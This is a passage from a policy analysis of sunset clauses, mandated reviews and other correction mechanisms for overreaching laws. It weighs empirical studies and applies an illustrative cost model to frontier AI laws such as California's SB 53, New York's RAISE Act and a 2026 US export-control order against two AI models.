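Courts can be slow even when a law is challenged on constitutional grounds. The Communications Decency Act and COPA raised similar free speech questions, but the case against COPA took more than seven times as long as the case against the Communications Decency Act. Matthew Green's challenge to the ban on breaking digital locks and Digital Rights Ireland's case on stored phone records each took more than seven years. Shreya Singhal's case took more than two years even though it began in India's Supreme Court.

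Courts can also act quickly without a special route. A judge could block COPA before it took effect because a temporary order needs much less evidence than a final ruling. The High Court in London ruled against the 2016 surveillance Act within about 17 months of its passage, after the EU's Court of Justice had decided a similar question. A special route therefore matters most for a final ruling on a new question.

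### Deadlines that change something

Six of the laws had sunset clauses, which helped in three cases. In the other three, the deadline had little effect because the government could easily avoid it. Parliament renewed the two motoring laws as part of bulk renewals, and President Clinton used emergency powers to keep export controls in force.

Colorado's start date pressured legislators as a sunset clause does, while nothing would happen if officials ignored the EU's review of its data retention directive. A clause therefore seems to work when inaction causes a change that officials can't easily reverse. Section 702 supports this, because Congress let it lapse expecting surveillance to continue.

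Inaction can also change the law in the wrong direction, as when an exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks expires. Even without a deadline, a review can lead to legislation if the government has its own reasons to legislate, as Britain's did after its 2023 surveillance review.

### Why the table cannot show cause

Sixteen of the 17 laws had some built-in mechanism, and in nine cases it played at least some part in a correction. These counts can't be used as a success rate, since most of the laws are well-known examples of overreach because somebody corrected them. A law that has a useless review clause and still burdens people today is much less likely to become a well-known example. The ages and delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason.

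Suppose that 200 laws overreach, 50 with sunset clauses and 150 without, and that legislators correct ten in each group. The laws with clauses are three times as likely to be corrected, at 20 percent against about 7 percent. But a list of the 20 corrected laws would show ten with clauses and ten without, as if the clauses made no difference. To see the effect, a researcher would also need to count the 180 uncorrected laws.

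Seventeen laws is also a very small sample, especially when they span 160 years and several legal systems. Laws with sunset clauses also differ from other laws in ways that affect how soon they change. Legislators often add a sunset clause because a law is rushed or controversial, as the PATRIOT Act was. Such a law already has critics who will try to change it, with or without an expiry date. It may also contain more mistakes than an ordinary law, so legislators would have more to correct.

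Larger studies can avoid some of these problems, but none of the studies below measures how long legislators take to correct an overreaching law. A study of Israel's parliament comes closest, because it tracks whether temporary laws expired. The others measure whether bills pass, how much support they have, how many rules a state keeps, or how fast its economy grows.

### Winning the first vote

*Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) tested whether a sunset clause helps a bill become law, using 1,025 randomly selected bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31 percent of the bills had a time limit, according to a summary in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Of those, 13 percent passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent bills.

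The raw comparison could mislead in either direction. For example, a sponsor who expects to lose may add a sunset clause to win votes. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the number of children each legislator had, which might influence the choice of a sunset clause without otherwise affecting the bill's chances of passing. They estimated that the average causal effect of a sunset clause on those chances was sixty percent across all bills, and about twenty percent for bills that already had one.

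These estimates support Gersen's view that temporary laws are easier to pass, but they depend on a strong assumption. Legislators with more children may also tend to be older or to belong to a particular party, and their bills might do better or worse for those reasons. Judging by the passage rates, only about 75 of the sampled bills became law, which is few for such a complicated model.

Underhill and Ayres looked for the same effect in public opinion. In the autumn of 2019 they paid 1,639 American adults, recruited online, to read about one proposed law each. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and its content was liberal, conservative or neutral. One version had no sunset clause. The other two would expire after five years, one unless Congress renewed it and the other unless the federal health department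 certified that it had worked.

Underhill and Ayres found that neither ordinary expiry dates nor clauses making renewal depend on evidence increased support overall. Both increased support for the conservative laws. Liberals were more willing to accept a conservative law if it had an expiry date, but conservatives were no more willing to accept a liberal law with one. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to compromise equally. Making renewal depend on evidence did not win significantly more support than an ordinary expiry date, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes such a clause will reassure sceptics.

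The difference between liberals and conservatives needs a second test. The experiment was large enough to study the whole sample but may have been too small to study each group separately, and Underhill and Ayres did not adjust for the number of statistical tests they ran. Their participants were also members of the public, who don't have to bargain over a bill or face a vote on renewing it.

### Winning the renewal

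Public support may also grow once a temporary measure exists. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments with Jewish Israelis in 2016. Participants read about a policy that would let security officers use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects, then decided whether to approve it.

In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, 59.2 percent approved the policy when it was new, compared with 74.8 percent when it was already in force and needed extending. Approval was similar whether the policy had existed for six months or five years. Participants had no information about whether the policy had worked, although some may have assumed that officials would only propose extending one that had.

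An expiry date made people more likely to approve a new policy when they could see the alternatives, but an expiry date alone did not increase approval significantly. In the third experiment, 395 people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary periods. Only 17.5 percent chose permanent approval, but another 43.8 percent chose a temporary period. In the second experiment, about 11 percent of those who had rejected a permanent policy then accepted it for six months.

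Motsenok and colleagues conclude that temporary measures can lead people down a slippery slope, because people accept a restriction as a compromise and later extend it because it is already in place. The experiments tested acceptance and extension on different people, so they did not show anyone doing both. They also involved only one policy, which was unusually severe. Still, the finding about extension suggests that renewal can be easy even without anything like Britain's bulk renewal bills, and that an expiry date may be a weaker safeguard than it seems when legislators first vote.

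### Whether legislators learn from temporary laws

Gersen's article offers a theory, a history and one case study, but no statistical sample. He expects temporary laws to improve decisions because legislators will know more when they vote again. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest if they have to return to the same legislators a few years later.

Gersen tested these ideas on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. Insurers had told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was uniquely difficult to insure. But parts of the industry had sought similar federal help with natural disasters in three earlier Congresses, and their testimony on terrorism did not emphasize this. Gersen calls the incomplete testimony "something of an embarrassment" for his theory. However, Congress considered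 several options before it renewed the programme with less generous terms and a new expiry date.

He also points out that a trial period can produce misleading evidence. If insurers expect a law to end in three years, they may behave differently than they would under a permanent one. He judges the record of temporary laws in this area "somewhat mixed", but still recommends them as the normal response to newly recognized risks.

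A much larger study gives less support to the idea that temporary laws make legislators learn. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) uses several methods to study temporary legislation in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Supporters of "experimentalist governance" want legislators to try a policy, gather evidence and revise it. In a summary of his results, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017), Bar-Siman-Tov says that they challenge the link between temporary laws and this approach, and show a wide gap between theory and what legislators do. Motsenok and colleagues cite case studies by Finn and by Ip in which sunset clauses in counterterrorism laws likewise produced neither more information nor more deliberation.

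But Bar-Siman-Tov also found that most of the temporary laws in his study had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislators nearly always renew them. Temporary laws grew from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, so they were not rare. He suggests that sunset clauses may be a useful way to end policies even if they don't make legislators better informed.

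A law can expire without being corrected. One that funds a one-year programme may end as planned, without anyone thinking it went too far. Some of a law's effects may also continue after it expires. Fagan (2013), in *After the sunset*, argues that a temporary law can change how organisations behave even after it ends. Similarly, web servers kept accepting export-grade encryption keys long after the export limit had ended.

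### Rules, spending and growth in American states

Since 1976, American states have used another kind of sunset law, which puts whole agencies or sets of regulations up for periodic renewal. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how these reviews work in Texas. An agency first evaluates itself, then the staff of a special commission study its performance and costs, and the commission holds public hearings. By one count, 36 states adopted such reviews. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, who found that 12 states had stopped using them, partly because the reviews cost too much and ended fewer agencies than expected.

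However, counting abolished agencies may understate the effect of sunset reviews. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center, describes the reviews as a bargaining tool that lets legislators influence an agency without closing it. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, published in Public Finance Review, compares all 50 states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective kind of review for reducing the amount of regulation. The amount of regulation is a closer measure of correction than public support is, but a state can reduce it by removing many harmless old rules while keeping the few that overreach.

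The most ambitious study, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's *An Iridescent Sunset* (Journal of Regulatory Economics, 2025), uses state data from 1963 to 2022. It compares economic growth before and after a state adopted a sunset law with growth in states that had not adopted one. This method assumes that, after adjusting for known differences, growth in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the laws. If people were already moving to the states that adopted sunset laws, the estimated effect of the laws could include growth that would have happened anyway.

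In the data summary for *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) estimate that sunset provisions raised economic output per person by about $14,000, or 59.8 percent. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives a smaller figure of about $9,000, or 27 percent, within ten years. He adds that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when the comparison excludes poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects.

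Even 27 percent is hard to believe, since it would mean that reviewing agencies and rules made a state more than a quarter richer. Jones and Quandt also compared each state with a weighted mix of other states. This method gave a more modest result, which was robust only for Tennessee, where output per person rose by about $3,000. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, Tennessee's administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. That makes Tennessee an interesting case, but one state can't show that the same law would work elsewhere.

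Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which promotes sunset laws in commentaries such as McLaughlin's "The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth". His affiliation doesn't make the results wrong, and he and Jones have published their data and code for others to check. But the institute's claim that "the evidence is in" goes well beyond their findings. Quandt and Jones say that earlier studies had not found greater efficiency or less waste, and had found no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and those with fewer.

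To measure correction directly, researchers would have to follow every law that a legislature passed in some period, including those that nobody ever corrected. They would also have to judge which laws overreached without knowing which had sunset clauses. The PATRIOT Act would allow a smaller comparison, because Congress gave expiry dates to only some of its powers. Researchers could compare how soon Congress narrowed the temporary powers and the permanent ones, which the same legislators passed on the same day. But Congress may have put expiry dates on the powers that worried its members most. It also made most of the temporary powers permanent in 2006, so very few faced a second deadline.

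## Correction provisions for frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws are too new for a study of how they are corrected, but some already contain rules about who may revise them and when. California requires a yearly report on its definitions, New York has authorized an office to write rules, and the European Commission can change one important number by itself. In June 2026, American officials used a law written for exports to impose a restriction on two AI models, then lifted it within three weeks.

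### California's yearly report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes. Smaller developers above the computation threshold have lighter duties. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

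Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how simple the test for coverage is, whether developers can apply it before training a model, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The official register of agency reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no end date for this duty.

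An earlier version of the bill would have allowed faster corrections by letting the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covered. By September 2025 legislators had replaced that power with the advisory report. They had a reasonable motive, since the attorney general also enforces the Act and could have widened his own jurisdiction. But if legislators ignore the report, the old definitions stay in force, much as Europe's data retention rules did after the critical evaluation of 2011.

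The review is also limited to definitions, so the department has no duty to examine the penalties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and wanted companies to have 60 days to fix violations. Legislators had already cut the maximum fine from $10 million. If the trade groups are right that the fine is still too high, the yearly report won't necessarily help them.

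### Rules that officials can change

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Like Colorado, New York rewrote its law before companies had to follow it. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

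*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's and gave rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. If Congress passes its own reporting rules, New York could spare companies a second set of reports without amending the statute.

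An office that can quickly narrow its rules can also widen them. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that Hochul thought the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". By mid-November, the office had opened registration for large developers and the attorney general had created a separate AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

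The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can change this threshold without proposing a new law, which makes correction much easier than it was for the data retention rules, but the Commission still has to choose to do it.

American states are copying one another's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety plans. Shared definitions make it cheaper for a company to comply in several states, but if a shared definition is wrong, each state has to correct it separately.

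### Federal bills and the three-year limit on state laws

Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

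Hashim and colleagues don't discuss expiry dates or compulsory reviews in their comparison. Their main complaint about timing is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. With that delay, a sunset clause that ended the Act three years after it passed would give legislators at most 18 months of experience with its main duties, and less if they started work on the renewal early.

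Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a separate bill on evaluating advanced AI. Solender reported in September that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it (*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

An earlier draft did have an expiry date, but it applied to a limit on the states' power to regulate AI. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these were laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. The states would then have regained their power unless Congress extended the limit. Like the temporary relaxation of encryption controls in 1996, the clause would have given companies a benefit that ended if nobody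 acted.

The time limit did not satisfy critics. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced considerable opposition to the idea. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The version before Congress in December does not override stronger state laws. Gersen may still be right that temporary laws are generally easier to pass, but three years was apparently too long for people who expected AI to change a great deal in that time.

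### Nineteen days in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release. He specified in the order that it did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that he couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

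Ten days later, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, and officials feared that people could use the model for cyberattacks. The department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

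Anthropic said that other companies' models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official said the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used the controls only as "a last resort". The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order.

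That is much faster than any correction in the earlier cases, but it may not have been a correction. Chatham House calls it a U-turn by the government. AEI, another think tank, thinks the government got what it wanted, and quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Without published reasons, it is hard to tell whether the government decided that its order had gone too far or used the order to win concessions and then no longer needed it.

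The order reached far beyond its apparent purpose. Officials worried about attackers, but they also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, and the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Still, a government that waits for a full public process may act too late against a real threat. Adam Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate even in his strongly critical article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

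Conner objects mainly to what followed. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration reportedly approved a general release. Conner thinks OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although OpenAI said it was already working with the government. By August officials had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

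The 2026 reversal helped Anthropic's customers but did not clarify the limits on what the government might do. A company that wants to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received has little guidance beyond the terms Anthropic accepted. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls such case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". By contrast, when the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption controls in January 2000, it published a rule setting out what every company could export.

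### Why a computation threshold becomes outdated

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both identify the most capable models partly by the number of computing operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, but it doesn't directly measure the model's capabilities, which are what legislators care about.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computers improve and companies spend more. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the yearly review is meant to address this "scope creep". An analysis described by JD Supra projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of those 200 would be well behind the frontier.

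Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, as an illustration, that today's most capable model took exactly 10²⁶ operations to train, that the operations needed for a given ability fall by two-thirds each year, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. In two years a developer could match today's model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and California's law would not cover the result. The largest run would by then take 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ would use only about a sixteenth of that, but the law would still treat it as a frontier model.

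SB 53 is meant to address both frontier models and dangerous abilities, but its threshold would then cover older kinds of model that are no longer at the frontier and miss an efficient model with dangerous abilities. Raising the threshold would exempt the older models but leave the efficient one even further below it, while lowering it enough to cover the efficient model would also cover many harmless ones. The limit on encryption exports was easier to fix because faster computers weakened every fixed key length, so officials only needed to raise the limit.

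California's revenue test reduces the number of companies with the heaviest duties, but it can miss risky models. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models. They also quoted an expert group, convened by the governor, that had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. Their objection is stronger for efficient models below 10²⁶ operations, because developers of models above that threshold have some duties whatever their revenue.

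Capability tests would come closer to the purpose of these laws, but nobody can test a model before it exists. The Department of Technology must prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, and counting operations fits both criteria better. The department must also consider federal thresholds. The president's June order uses capability tests, but the Atlantic Council notes that the benchmarks are classified, so California may have no published federal standard to compare with its own.

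### When a sunset clause is worth having

A simple calculation shows what the case for a sunset clause depends on. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the chance that a law is overbroad, meaning that it overreaches in any way, not only in its effect on speech. Let *a* be the chance that legislators never amend an overbroad permanent law, and *r* the chance that they renew an overbroad expiring law unchanged. Let *s* be the chance that a sound law lapses because it has an expiry date. *C* is the harm from leaving an overbroad law in place, and *L* is the harm from losing a sound one.

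A permanent law has an expected cost of *paC*. An expiring law has an expected cost of *prC* from bad renewals and (1 − *p*)*sL* from lapses. The sunset clause is therefore worth having if

*p*(*a* − *r*)*C* > (1 − *p*)*sL*.

If *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.1 and *C* = 1, the left side is 0.4 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.12, and the right side is 0.6 × 0.1 × *L*, or 0.06*L*. The clause is then worthwhile only if *L* is below 2, meaning that losing a good law does less than twice as much harm as keeping a bad one. The next table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

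| Change | The clause pays if *L* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Overbreadth is more likely (*p* = 0.6) | 4.5 |
| Careless renewal is more likely (*r* = 0.7) | 0.67 |
| A lapse is very unlikely (*s* = 0.02) | 10 |
| Permanent laws are easier to amend and lapses more likely (*a* = 0.6, *s* = 0.2) | 0.33 |

If *r* is as high as *a*, legislators renew bad laws as often as they would have left them alone, so the clause is never worth including. Britain's bulk renewals of the 20 mph limit came close to this.

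The formula overstates the value of sunset clauses because it leaves out the useful provisions that are lost when an overbroad law lapses. The 1903 motor law, for example, contained number plates and driving licences as well as the speed limit. Suppose an overbroad law also has a one in ten chance of lapsing altogether, at the same cost *L*. That adds 0.04*L* to the cost of the clause, which is then worth including only if *L* is below 1.2.

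### Frontier AI in the calculation

A lapse in a frontier AI law could do enormous harm, because some of the damage can't be undone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". But *L* is the expected harm from a lapse, so it also depends on how much a lapse would raise the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as an overbroad law, and a lapse raised its probability by one in a thousand, *L* would be 10. With the other numbers unchanged, a sunset clause would be worthwhile only if the chance of an accidental lapse were below 2 percent.

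*L* is probably much lower for a disclosure law than for a law that lets officials stop a dangerous model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that it and many other developers already followed the practices the bill required. Developers might therefore continue those practices during a short lapse. Anthropic also warned that without the law, competition could push companies to weaken their safety programmes, so a long lapse would do more harm.

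The harm from overbreadth can also be large, particularly when the law gives power to the government. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could give his own party early access to new models, or hold back a company while approving its competitor. The formula depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so if *C* is 5 instead of 1, the clause is worthwhile as long as *L* is below 10.

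Rapid change in AI raises *p*, since a rule that fits today's models may not fit next year's. It also raises the chance that a law becomes too weak, which the formula leaves out. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to strengthen a weak law, but also gives opponents a chance to end it.

Lobbying probably weakens the case for sunset clauses in AI law. AI companies are well organised, and Colorado's experience suggests that they can get a burdensome law changed even if it has no expiry date, which lowers *a*. They could also block the renewal of a sound law, which raises *s*. The last row of the table shows the combined effect of these two changes. Lobbying could instead favour sunset clauses if large developers came to like an overbroad law because it burdened smaller rivals. They would then oppose amendments and support renewal, raising both *a* and *r*, and the value of the clause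 would depend on which rose more.

AI companies also help write the laws. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators became public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads as though the company's business interests had prevailed. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, so it is risky to assume that a lobby always wants less law or always wants more.

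### Who wants laws to expire

The best general case for expiry is Gersen's argument for temporary laws when a risk is newly recognized, and it fits frontier AI well. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that favours independent checks on AI companies, also worries about fixed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". But he proposes a market of independent verifiers, which a permanent law could create.

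People who want strict regulation may also have reason to support sunset clauses. Hashim fears that a weak federal law would delay stronger regulation, because Congress would feel it had dealt with the subject. An expiry date would make Congress return to it. This only helps if supporters of stronger rules expect to be in a better position by then. Expectations of this kind also divided the two sides over when to renew section 702.

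The case against expiry is strongest for binding safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories don't mention sunset clauses, but they call mandatory standards and independent audits a minimum, and a lapse would remove both. Hashim and colleagues think even 18 months is a very long wait for the SAFE AI Act's main measures, given the pace of AI. Companies would also have reason to object, because they would have to invest in audits and staff without knowing whether the duties would continue.

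Atlantic Council recommends a durable statute that binds future administrations, but it would have emergency orders against a widely used model expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Officials would also have to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. Treating the statute and the orders differently is sensible because an emergency order is the kind of decision most likely to rest on poor information. An accidental lapse would do little harm, since the government could renew an order it still needed.

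The June order lasted only 19 days, so a 30-day limit would not have ended it sooner. The limit might have improved Anthropic's bargaining position, because the company would have known that the government needed new evidence to extend the order. Someone other than the official who issued the order would also have to judge that evidence. President Clinton renewed his own emergency every August to keep export controls in force, and an AI order could last as long if renewal were a formality.

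### Other ways to force a decision

Legislators can put an expiry date on one provision instead of a whole law. Two examples are the three-year limit on state AI laws and Colorado companies' right, until 2030, to fix violations before the attorney general acts. An expiry date would suit a computation threshold, which is likely to become outdated sooner than a duty to report accidents.

A threshold can't just disappear, though, because the law would then cover either everyone or no one. It needs a fallback rule that applies if legislators do nothing. California, for example, could let the Department of Technology's latest recommendation take effect after a year unless the legislature rejects it. Legislators who refused to let the attorney general redefine the law might dislike this too, but they would keep a veto, and the department, unlike the attorney general, doesn't enforce the Act.

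A fallback rule can also soften the expiry of a whole law by keeping its most important duties in force. If it reduced *L* from 10 to 1.5, and the other numbers stayed the same, the sunset clause would be worthwhile because *L* would be below 2. But legislators are more likely to let a law lapse when the effects are milder, as happened when members of Congress let section 702 expire believing that surveillance would continue. If *s* doubled to 0.2, *L* would have to be below 1, so the clause would no longer be worthwhile.

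Expedited judicial review would help with constitutional questions. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could raise a free speech question, because two federal appeals courts have treated source code as protected speech, although one later withdrew its opinion. Companies would learn early whether such a requirement was lawful, but expedited review would do little about a threshold that was merely expensive or badly chosen. It would also be too slow for emergencies, since even the expedited panel that heard the case against the Communications Decency Act took 124 days to rule. The Center for American Progress wants companies to be able to challenge any restriction on a model in court, and Congress to be able to override any restriction. A judge could issue a temporary order within days, but an override passed as an ordinary bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to defeat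 his veto.

Legislators could also require themselves to vote on a review's recommendations. California's legislature, for example, could be required to hold a recorded vote on each year's recommendations by a set date, with the existing law staying in force if legislators rejected them. Suppose this lowered *a*, the chance that an overbroad law goes unamended, from 0.8 to 0.6. The benefit would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, and would not depend on the harm from a lapse because the law could not lapse. A sunset clause gains 0.12 − 0.06*L* with the original numbers, so the duty to vote would be better whenever *L* was above about 0.67.

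This device is weak because a legislature can usually suspend its own procedures, and it can vote for no change without reading the report. Still, a recorded vote would give people burdened by a bad definition something to lobby for, and people the definition fails to protect would learn which legislators refused to fix it. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, but SB 53 does not require legislators to respond to them.
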